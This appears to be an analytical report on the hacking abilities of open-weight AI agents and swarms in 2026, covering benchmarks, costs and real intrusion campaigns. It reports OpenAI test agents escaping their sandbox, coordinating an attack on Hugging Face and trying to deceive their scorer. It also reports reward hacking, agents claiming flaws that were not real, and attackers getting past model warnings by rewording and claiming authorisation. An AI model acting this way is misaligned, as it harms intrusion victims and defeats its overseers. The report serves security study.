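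One of the ranges, Doing Life, imitates a small company that follows basic security guidance. Every machine has real-time antivirus software, the weaker login methods are disabled, and machines sign their network traffic to make tampering harder. K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten runs are too few to rank the models, since three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy.

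Moonshot had announced in October that it had reduced K3.1 Pro's offensive hacking abilities, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports. AISI found that the model could still break into a network with basic defences, though its results don't show how strong the model would have been without the reduction.

### The capability gap in December 2026

AISI says the gap has "broadly held" since July, when it put it at four to seven months. Matching models by their results gives similar figures across several tests:

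| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI's combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| AISI's three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months |

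The figure for K3.1 Pro is closer to five months if counted to November, when people could first download it. Closed models have also improved. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it is better at finding vulnerabilities. K3.1 Pro has caught up with the closed models of June but would trail those of December.

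The danger can grow even if the gap stays the same, because open-weight models keep improving. In June, the best of them typically stalled a third of the way through a network with no active defences. By November, one open-weight model could sometimes get all the way through a network with antivirus software and sensible settings.

The choice of test also affects the measured gap. Leading models look equal on an easy test because they all score near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* argues that this is why Mythos Preview looked no better than GPT-5.5 on older benchmarks, although it was much better at developing exploits. Anthropic says that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough when it released Mythos Preview, and it worked with the academics who then produced ExploitBench and ExploitGym. AISI checked its short tasks for a related problem by running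 its full set of 96 with a limit of 50 million tokens per task. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

### Known flaws and new ones

ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws, so a model's training data may have included fixes, analyses and even exploits for them. The Japanese results can't show whether GLM-5.3 worked out its exploits or partly reproduced them from its training data.

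Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and found direct evidence that the model drew on its memory of the code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, and this contributed to the answer, sometimes as an early clue and sometimes only as support for what the model had already found. Spotting a planted change by comparing a program with a known original takes much less skill than finding a flaw in unfamiliar code.

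That test did not forbid the use of memory. In separate tests, Irregular banned GLM-5.3 from writing out remembered code, but the model repeatedly did so word for word and used the code to reach correct answers. Pogorelec reports that Irregular regards this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected answer by breaking a rule that the test depends on. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the problem affects the scores of both open-weight and closed models.

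These findings make the scores weaker evidence of how agents would perform against new flaws or a company's private software. They matter less for attacks on popular open-source programs, because a criminal's agent would also have memorized that code.

Evidence on how well these models find and exploit new flaws is mixed. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests whether models can find vulnerabilities in real targets. K3 made progress there but had no verified success, and Irregular says that GLM-5.2 also failed to turn its research into an attack that demonstrably worked. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. That is the company's own count, and finding a flaw is only one step toward exploiting it.

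Attackers may not need to find new flaws. Open-source projects often publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update, and in the meantime anyone can work out the flaw from the fix. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases of Firefox. In a similar experiment by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. ExploitBench also gives the model a flawed program and its fix, so it is a better guide to this threat than to the discovery of unknown flaws.

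### Test networks and defended ones

ExploitBench runs V8 on its own, but in a real browser V8 sits inside a sandbox that limits what hijacked code can reach. An attacker who takes control of V8 must still escape the sandbox to control the computer. *ExploitGym* examines such protections by switching them on and off. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of its test cases and GPT-5.5 for 120. Models still had some success with widely used defences on, so these defences evidently reduce the threat but don't remove it.

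The Last Ones is also easier than a real company network. No defenders monitor it, the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a path to the end exists. A well-run company may have no such path, and its security team can disconnect a machine or reset passwords during an attack. Doing Life is somewhat closer to a real network because its antivirus software and signed traffic block some easy routes. But these defenses are fixed, and an agent that can get around them may still fail against people who respond to its actions.

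Few outsiders can check the range results. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENTCYBERRANGE* that most public benchmarks test isolated skills, while open, repeatable ranges with many machines are scarce. Researchers can rerun ExploitBench themselves, but they depend largely on a few institutes and companies for results on attacks against whole networks.

### Lack of skill or a lost thread

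An agent that stops at step 11 may not know how to do step 12, or it may know how but have forgotten a password it found earlier or used up its budget on a dead end. AISI says that its records of how far each model got aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Irregular thinks the remaining gap lies less in basic security knowledge than in staying coherent over a long operation and recovering from setbacks. Its earlier tests, reported in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, fit this view. GLM-5.2 did best on short technical tasks, some of which needed several steps of exploitation, but it solved none of the longer scenarios. K3 did better partly because it kept track of the attack and interpreted the output of its tools correctly.

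Small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and one failure ended the run, a model that succeeded at each step 93% of the time would finish about one run in ten, as K3 did. At 99%, it would finish about seven in ten, like the best closed model. Real steps vary in difficulty and agents can retry, so these percentages are not estimates of the models' reliability. But the example shows how two models with similar knowledge could get very different results.

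Lack of skill still explains some failures. K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on all 41 tasks that tested it, although these tasks are much shorter than an attack on a network. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had trained for this kind of work, succeeded on seven.

An attacker can fix some agent failures more easily than others. If a model can't write the exploit, its operator needs a better model or a human expert. If the model loses track of a long task, the operator can check its progress, put its earlier findings back into the prompt, or use a harness that records them better. The tests measure agents working alone, so they may underestimate what the same models could do with a competent human supervisor.

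## What many agents add, and what they cost to run

Other agents can provide much of the supervision that an agent would otherwise need from a human on a long attack. In a typical swarm, a coordinator breaks the operator's goal into jobs, assigns them to workers and uses the results to decide what to try next. Workers may specialise, with one reading source code, another testing a website and a third checking their findings. They share notes to avoid repeating each other's failed attempts.

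The operator can aim the whole swarm at a single target, with each worker trying a different way in, and so make more attempts in the same time. The operator can also give each worker its own target and reach many more organisations with little extra labour for each. The Last Ones would take a human expert 20 hours, so one person working full time could attack two such networks a week. An operator with a hundred agents can try a hundred at once, although most attempts may fail.

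### Teams compared with single agents

*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents built to make open-weight models better at writing exploits. A planner proposes up to three routes, three workers test them at the same time, and a controller accepts a result only if running the program confirms it. The shared notes contain confirmed facts, failed ideas and reusable code, but not the workers' full records. This limits how much text the planner has to process, which helps because models tend to lose track of a task as that text grows.

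The agent team was compared with OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, on two benchmarks, with both using GLM-5.2. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and CVE-Bench has 40 tasks based on serious flaws in real web applications.

| Test | Solved by one agent | Solved by the team |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35 | 39 |
| CVE-Bench, agent told about the flaw | 35 | 40 |
| CVE-Bench, agent not told about the flaw | 26 | 39 |

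The team helped most when the agents had to find the flaw themselves, which involves searching in many places. Both set-ups had eight hours per task, but three workers can do more in that time than one agent, so some of the gain may come from extra computing.

To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues ran a further experiment on 40 ExploitGym tasks, switching to the stronger GLM-5.3 and removing one part of the design at a time.

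| Version of the team | Solved out of 40 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 30 | $8.61 |
| Without parallel work | 18 | $13.95 |
| Without division into stages | 24 | $14.30 |
| Without expert knowledge | 24 | $15.90 |
| Without shared memory | 28 | $10.50 |

When the team had to try its routes one after another, it used 72% more tokens and still solved far fewer tasks, so extra computing can't explain the benefit of parallel work. Speed can't explain it either, because successful attempts took about two hours either way. Trying several routes at once seems to have kept the team from spending most of its effort on a bad one. But people supplied the expert knowledge, so part of the complete team's success is due to that knowledge and not to the number of agents. Without shared memory, the team solved two fewer tasks, a difference small enough to be chance.

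*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, a May 2026 study of web hacking puzzles, also found that teams with a planner worked more systematically than single agents, which often took sensible steps without an overall plan. But in the experiments for *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), single agents beat most of the multi-agent systems on capture-the-flag tests. Many teams are designed to work around the limit on how much text a model can handle, and newer models can handle more, so dividing a job among specialists may matter less as models improve. Searching in parallel could remain useful.

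Some comparisons also use a setup that favours the team. In *When LLMs Team Up* (2026), the team's agents worked through a multi-agent framework, while a person had to type in the single agent's commands and copy back the results. Any difference in performance could come from this setup as well as from teamwork.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

These teams had only a handful of agents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in a real intrusion, though no human had told them to attack anyone. This was the intrusion that Hugging Face later investigated with GLM-5.2.

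While testing its models on ExploitGym, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. They began looking for ways to cheat, found a way to exchange messages, and got out of the test environment. Two staff members of METR, a testing organisation, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents. OpenAI confirmed the larger figure.

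The agents organised themselves. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the message board while it was active. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Others acted as recruiters and persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group useful information. Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability, even a very long-lived one, could probably not have achieved some of the group's results.

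The attack also shows how quickly a discovery can spread. Early on 11 July, one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. Another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to work on the intrusion. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the processes that handle data for its users. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours.

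Coordination was far from perfect. The coordinator reported "too many duplicate efforts", and the agents sometimes came into conflict despite inventing signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. Activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply on 12 July, partly because many agents' runs had ended, including those of every central attack coordinator the investigators had identified. The agents had also found little that would help them cheat.

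A criminal might not get the same performance from an open-weight model. A closed research model did most of the work, and OpenAI had trained it specifically for persistence and collaboration. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also closed, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. The incident is still relevant to open-weight models because it shows what a large group of sufficiently capable agents can do without human direction. OpenAI warns that attackers may adopt such groups.

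### Shared mistakes, noise and supervision

Copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. If none of them recognises a kind of flaw, adding more copies won't help find it. Shared notes can also spread an error to the whole group. The OpenAI agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their actions to check whether they had cheated. They worked out early how to produce the answers they needed, but spent days on ways to deceive the scorer. More than 15% of the coordinator's assignments concerned altering those records.

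Agents also report successes they haven't had. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models searched for flaws in the core of Windows. GLM-5.3 reported 26 flaws, but only 13 were real. If a worker passes on a false finding and nobody checks it, others may build on it. Wang and colleagues' controller is meant to prevent this, but it uses more computing.

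A hundred agents also produce many more failed logins and unusual commands than one, and these can give an attacker away. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). But defenders have to sort through all of these actions to find the few that succeeded, and they may misread what they find. On 27 June, during an earlier run of the same test, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious scanning. Staff traced it to the agents, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

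People can still add a lot to what agents do. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), 20 people tested a company-style network with help from AI and 20 without it. Thirteen of those with AI got into the internal network, compared with three of those without. An agent working by itself made good progress in the outer part of the network but never got inside. Only one agent was tested this way, and a better one might have succeeded, but the result suggests that operators gain more from helping agents than from letting them work alone.

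But a person doesn't have time to supervise hundreds of agents closely. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe giving swarms of coding agents scientific topics to explore. Within weeks, they had so many results that they expected a full review to take months. A criminal with files from a hundred networks might have a similar backlog. Agents could sort some of it, but then their mistakes would matter again.

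### What repetition gains

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

For example, suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of the 41 ExploitBench tasks and builds a complete exploit in 50 of the 410 attempts. Then p is 50/410, or about 12%. For ten attempts, the formula gives 1 − (360/410)^10, so the agent would appear to solve about 73% of the tasks even though about seven in eight of its attempts fail.

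This is right only if all the tasks are equally hard for the agent. The same 50 successes could be distributed very differently:

| Distribution of the 50 successes | Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| A 12% chance on each of the 41 tasks | About 30 (73%) |
| A 50% chance on 10 tasks and none on the others | About 10 (24%) |
| Certain success on 5 tasks and none on the others | 5 (12%) |

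In the last case, the agent solves as many tasks with one attempt as with ten. The average success rate is the same in every row, but once an agent has solved an easy task, solving it again doesn't increase the number of tasks solved, so the formula's result is too high whenever difficulty varies.

Tasks vary in difficulty for open-weight agents. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) covers twelve set-ups, each with three runs at ten tasks. The agents had to create an input that used a known flaw to crash a program. Nearly all the set-ups succeeded where a small file was enough, but only the strongest succeeded where the known solution was tens or hundreds of kilobytes. The correlation between file size and success rate was −0.81, where −1 would mean that every increase in size went with a lower success rate.

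Researchers can avoid the formula by repeating the test and counting the distinct tasks the agent solves at least once. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) defines pass@k this way, with k as the number of attempts.

Attempts on a real network are not independent either. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, who then fix the weakness or block the attacker, making later attempts less likely to succeed. But agents that share notes can learn from each other's failures, which has the opposite effect.

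Clustering matters much less to an operator who will accept any victim. If 410 different organisations had the same mix of easy and hard weaknesses as the 410 attempts in the example, one attempt at each would still produce about 50 break-ins on average, however uneven the chances were. A swarm that tries many targets can therefore be dangerous even if repeated attempts at a single well-defended target rarely succeed.

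### What the runs cost

AISI estimated the price of one run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range, using the prices that the models' developers advertise. From its figures, one can work out how many complete runs $10,000 would buy:

| Model | Price per run | Runs for $10,000 | Progress on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | 117 | Further than GLM-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | 117 | About as far as GLM-5.2 |
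| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 217 | Stalled after step 11 on average |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 8,403 | Less far than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

V4-Pro is so cheap that it would give as many successes for the money as Opus even if each run were 71 times less likely to succeed. But if V4-Pro can't get past a certain step, even 8,403 runs will fail. The price advantage is more certain on easier work. On short tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. In a similar comparison, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed.

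The search for flaws in Windows had similar results. DeepSeek's model had the lowest cost per distinct flaw, at $11, but each of the three open-weight models found only 13 to 19 flaws, while the best closed model found 116. Someone who can use any flaw might choose the cheapest model, but finding a flaw in a particular component might require paying for the best one.

More capable open-weight models are also affordable. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports AISI's figure of about $42 per successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If this excludes the cost of failed runs, the full cost per success would be higher. It would be about $140 if three in ten runs succeeded, as on the Doing Life range, and failed runs cost as much as successful ones.

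Even a large swarm might not cost much by the standards of organised crime. Seven hundred agents, each using 100 million tokens at AISI's price for GLM-5.2, would cost about $32,000. This estimate covers only running the model, not the operator's time or whatever the group spends on hiding its identity. It also doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 could coordinate so many agents.

### Where the computing power comes from

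Running a model on one's own hardware keeps requests private but limits the size of the swarm. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the programmer jyn (2026) estimates that equipment for GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller and faster relative of GLM-5.3, costs $5,000 to $15,000. In one reported test, an Nvidia machine costing about $6,000 produced around 20 tokens a second, and jyn expected about 30 from a new Apple computer starting at $9,500.

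At 30 tokens a second, a machine writes about 2.6 million tokens a day. Agents also read a lot of text. Reading is faster than writing, but a computer like this would still suit a few agents better than hundreds. It is also unclear how well the smaller model can hack. When jyn wrote the post in September 2026, the available scores were for the full GLM-5.3, and jyn assumed the smaller version would do about as well or slightly worse.

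An operator can rent GPUs to run larger models or more agents. Anthropic's costs for removing GLM-5.3's refusals work out at about $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, eight GPUs would cost $384 a day. The operator still controls the model, but the rental company has account and payment details that investigators could trace, and it can switch the machines off.

Hosted open-weight services require even less preparation and charge by the token. They also tend to screen for hacking less strictly than the developers of closed models do. *MobileCybench* (2026), which tests how well agents find flaws in phone apps, used accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had approved for cybersecurity work. A safeguard still interrupted one run with Claude Opus 4.8 while the model was building an exploit. The study ran GLM-5.2 through the American host Together AI, which had no equivalent approval scheme. Such a host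 may still ban customers who misuse the model.

Some operators use someone else's computing power. Companies sometimes accidentally leave a model server open to the internet or expose the keys to a paid AI account. Using either without permission is called LLMjacking. The owner pays for the computing, and the hijacker avoids account bans because the account isn't theirs.

In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent that does this automatically. Its researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent their complete instructions to it. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the hijacked model was supposed to direct the attack itself. The model was to look for new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software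 that mines cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

A hijacker can use only the model the victim runs, which may be weak or may refuse. These operators had included a jailbreak to get commercial models to comply. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so Symantec's finding shows what the operators intended but not how well the agent works against real targets. Many others were also looking for exposed models. During the monitoring period, the honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, most of them searching for AI services, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed configuration files.

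## Intrusions carried out with AI agents

Early in 2026, attackers were experimenting with agents but seldom relying on them. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026), published in March, describes these experiments as "not yet observed at scale" and limited by the agents' unreliability and the operational risk. By autumn this had changed. Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw roughly 45 attacks using agents in September and 126 in the first 30 days of October.

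The count nearly tripled in a month, but it covers only what CrowdStrike saw. CrowdStrike may have become better at recognising the tools, and a wave of software flaws in October may have given attackers more openings. The count also doesn't separate open-weight models from closed ones, so evidence about the models has to come from individual campaigns.

### ARTEX, a harness that works with any model

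Several of the autumn campaigns used the same harness, ARTEX. A Chinese developer published it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weaknesses. Like the agent teams that researchers have tested, it has a planner, workers and shared notes, and the workers run ordinary hacking tools, according to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026).

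ARTEX began as open-source software, but it is not an AI model. An operator can connect it to an open-weight model or a closed one, so finding traces of ARTEX on a victim's network isn't enough to identify the model the attacker used.

The developer stopped publishing the code on 8 October because of the misuse. By then, other people had made more than 12,000 copies to work on. *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (YAC News, 2026) reports that the FBI warned at the end of November that some of these copies and a paid edition were still in use. Withdrawing a popular harness evidently works no better than withdrawing a model's weights. One of the copies contained a backdoor, a hidden means of access, so criminals who download such tools can be hacked themselves.

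Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used ARTEX. Two have names ending in "Typhoon", Microsoft's label for Chinese state groups, and two in "Sleet", its label for North Korean ones. Microsoft found that the six groups used ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as surveying networks, attacking passwords and exploiting web applications.

### Vapor Panda

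The best-documented campaign is by Vapor Panda, an espionage group that CrowdStrike links to China. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence companies. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) identifies the models as DeepSeek "and another commercial LLM". According to Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group mostly used DeepSeek, and CrowdStrike couldn't identify the other model.

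Figures for the number of victims range from nine to about 140. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, where they installed a backdoor. It also told Kapko that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or organisations it believed, with moderate confidence, had been broken into. The figure of 140 is 70% of 200 targets, so it includes many probable victims. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) lists extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries and a break-in at an interior ministry in the Middle East.

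CrowdStrike learned an unusual amount about the operation because the attackers' control server was intermittently open to the internet. The company recovered transcripts in which a person gave the agents instructions in Chinese at important moments. At a pharmaceutical company, the operator told them to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software, as Trent (2026) describes in *ARTEX at Scale*. For an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a stolen 2022 copy of a mail server's directory, including keys that had probably not changed since. The agents used the keys to read mailboxes and then reached the internal network.

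The agents did the rest, much faster than a person could. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko that human intruders typically enter up to 40 commands an hour, whereas with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion. That is equal to 14 of AISI's full-length runs on a cyber range. Reading that many tokens would cost about $17 at the price AISI used for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The actual cost may have been quite different, because the public accounts don't specify the version of DeepSeek and the second model may have cost more.

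The methods were familiar, and CrowdStrike thinks the group's mission has not changed. The agents let a small team pursue more targets.

The transcripts are strong evidence that the attackers used DeepSeek, but the link to China is harder for outsiders to check. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press account it summarises cites confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike has followed the group since 2021, however, so its attribution does not rest only on the language of the prompts.

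### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise customers

Microsoft described a separate ARTEX campaign on 21 October. ConnectWise sells software for managing other companies' IT, including a service that backs up their Microsoft 365 data. The service needs permission to access its customers' accounts, and attackers who stole its credentials could use the same permission. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state.

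The most often quoted figure is that the group's AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 tenants, the separate areas that Microsoft sets up for each customer organisation. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes sign-in attempts, while IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) says that the group used ARTEX to "reach" the tenants, which could suggest that it broke into all of them. Microsoft says that most of the group's targeting failed, but that it gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations".

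The agents made up to 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. A simple script could match that rate, so it isn't evidence of a huge swarm. Much of the activity was wasted, with nearly 98% ending in lockout responses and 48 accounts each having more than 1,000 failed attempts, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). There were more than 111,000 failures on 11 October, which would take less than 40 minutes at the top speed.

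Other parts of the campaign are harder to explain as ordinary automation. In several attacks, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Wiz, a security company that studied related attacks on software vendors, found that the agent was downloading a site's code and documentation within minutes of first contact. A fixed script can also download files, but a model can read them and choose an attack to suit the site.

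Microsoft connected the campaign to Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses that ConnectWise had published with addresses from its own investigations. The match is fairly good evidence that the two sets of attacks are linked, but it doesn't show which model the attackers used. Greig doesn't name one, and ARTEX works with any model, so the case can't count as a confirmed use of an open-weight model.

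### Criminals and lone attackers using DeepSeek

Before Vapor Panda, another attacker combined ARTEX with DeepSeek to break into several South Korean financial institutions and steal data between late September and early October 2026. The compromised systems included a bank's loan service for brokers and another bank's mobile system for its staff. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, but also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's hosted model Grok 4.6, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

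The attacker ran GLM-5.3 and Grok through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness. The newspaper also reports that the attacker asked "Claude" where to sell Korean data. Since Claude Code was running other models, a model other than Anthropic's may have answered.

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) does not tie the attack to a known group. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It also found a request for a CV with the details of a 26-year-old educated in Guangdong, but cannot confirm that this person carried out the attacks (Stanciuc, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, 2026). The amount of stolen data is unconfirmed.

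Deepwatch describes attacks on government and financial systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan that also combined DeepSeek and Claude Code. DeepSeek V4-Pro did the reasoning and Claude Code executed the commands. Analysts have high confidence that the operators were Chinese and suspect that a state sponsored them. As in the South Korean case, the use of Claude Code does not by itself mean that the attackers used a Claude model.

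An earlier attack, in July 2026, was much closer to fully autonomous. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, traced it to a Chinese speaker, probably working alone, who connected DeepSeek to an open-source harness called Hermes Agent. The attacker sent one instruction over Telegram. The agent then found systems on the internet and chose published exploits without further human input, according to Aviatrix, a network security company.

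The agent attacked more than 460 targets and broke into three, a success rate of about 0.7%. Many attempts failed because the exploit didn't fit the target's configuration. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) reports that the attacker obtained login cookies from the three systems. Three break-ins from a single message may still be worthwhile to an attacker who will accept any victim.

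Attackers can also build a model into malware. SecureWorld gives the example of LameHug, which Ukraine's national cyber response team reported and which has ties to the Russian group APT28. LameHug gets its instructions from a Qwen model hosted in the cloud, which the host can switch off. It is not a swarm, since a single model directs the malware.

### The ransomware affiliates

Ransomware groups usually supply malware to affiliates, who break into organisations and share the proceeds. In October 2026, the security company SOCRadar found a server exposed by affiliates of two such groups, INC and The Gentlemen. The server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. The main operator appears to speak Russian and also provides infrastructure to other criminals. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) estimates the number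 of targeted organisations at 62.

The human operators wrote a prompt for each victim and reviewed every step, while the agents carried out the intrusions. This was far from an autonomous swarm, but it reduced the operators' manual work. The agents helped to exploit remote-access systems, and the operators used AI to keep track of victims, stolen passwords and progress. Their greatest advantage was password reuse, a long-standing weakness. In one case, a single reused password opened the victim's remote access, servers, backups and security software. The operators had mixed results against the security products that large companies use.

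SOCRadar describes the models as "OpenRouter-hosted commercial models", which doesn't establish whether they were open-weight. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models, both open-weight and closed, through a single account, and "commercial" describes only how the attackers obtained them. The models sometimes refused requests, and the operator then presented the request as an authorised security test instead of switching to another model. These refusals don't show that the models were closed, because open-weight models have refusal training too.

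The Russian security company Kaspersky described a similar division of labour in attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The operators broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around, then waited two weeks before installing an agent. The harness was CyberStrikeAI, another open-source tool for penetration testing, and the model is unknown.

After installation, the agent needed two minutes to secure its access and examine the first machine. It mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later, it moved to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour. It took three to four days to go from installation to control of the administrators' accounts, but these activities took only about six hours of that time. The agent may have spent much of the rest waiting for its operators. Kaspersky did not name a group, but Chinese-language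 comments in the code and other clues suggest that the operators speak Chinese.

### Two campaigns on closed models

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a small number of the attempts succeeded.

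The 80% to 90% figure, the best-known fact about the operation, is better evidence that the group saved labour than that it could have managed without people. An agent that runs thousands of scans does most of the work by volume, even if a person makes every important decision.

The second case involved a much less capable attacker. In June 2026, OALABS Research reported that one person had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. The attacker had copied an instance of Claude onto other people's servers, and one of the owners contacted OALABS. This gave the researchers the full prompt history, according to *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026).

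The attacker's prompts were vague and full of mistakes, with instructions such as "recon this". The models identified exposed services, wrote the exploits, collected the data and estimated how much money the attacker could make. An attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed.

Claude and GPT-5.2 raised ten policy warnings between them in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the attacker got past each warning by using milder language and repeating that the work was authorised. Uren argues that the attacker could now carry out the same attacks with Qwen 3.6 on a private machine. This is plausible because the attacks were simple, but nobody has repeated them with Qwen.

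The attacker had also asked Claude to edit a CV on one of the hijacked servers. OALABS could identify a young man in Addis Ababa from the CV's full name, location and education history, which is unusually direct evidence for an attribution in this field.

### The campaigns compared

| Campaign | Model | Agents | What people decided | Result | Reported by | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
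| Espionage, disclosed November 2025 | Claude (closed) | Several | Targets and main steps | About 30 targets, few breached | Anthropic | Chinese state group, in Anthropic's judgement |
| LameHug | Qwen (open-weight, hosted) | One model directing malware | Unknown | Unknown | Ukraine's cyber response team | Ties to Russia's APT28 |
| 14 companies, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (closed) | More than 1,000 sessions | Broad goals, rewording after warnings | At least 14 companies hacked | OALABS | One person, named in a CV |
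| 460 targets, July 2026 | DeepSeek (open-weight) | One | One starting instruction | Three systems breached | Unit 42 | Chinese speaker, probably alone |
| South Korean banks | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3 (open-weight), Grok 4.6 (hosted) | An ARTEX team of unknown size | Few details known | Data stolen, amount unconfirmed | CrowdStrike | Chinese speaker, moderate confidence |
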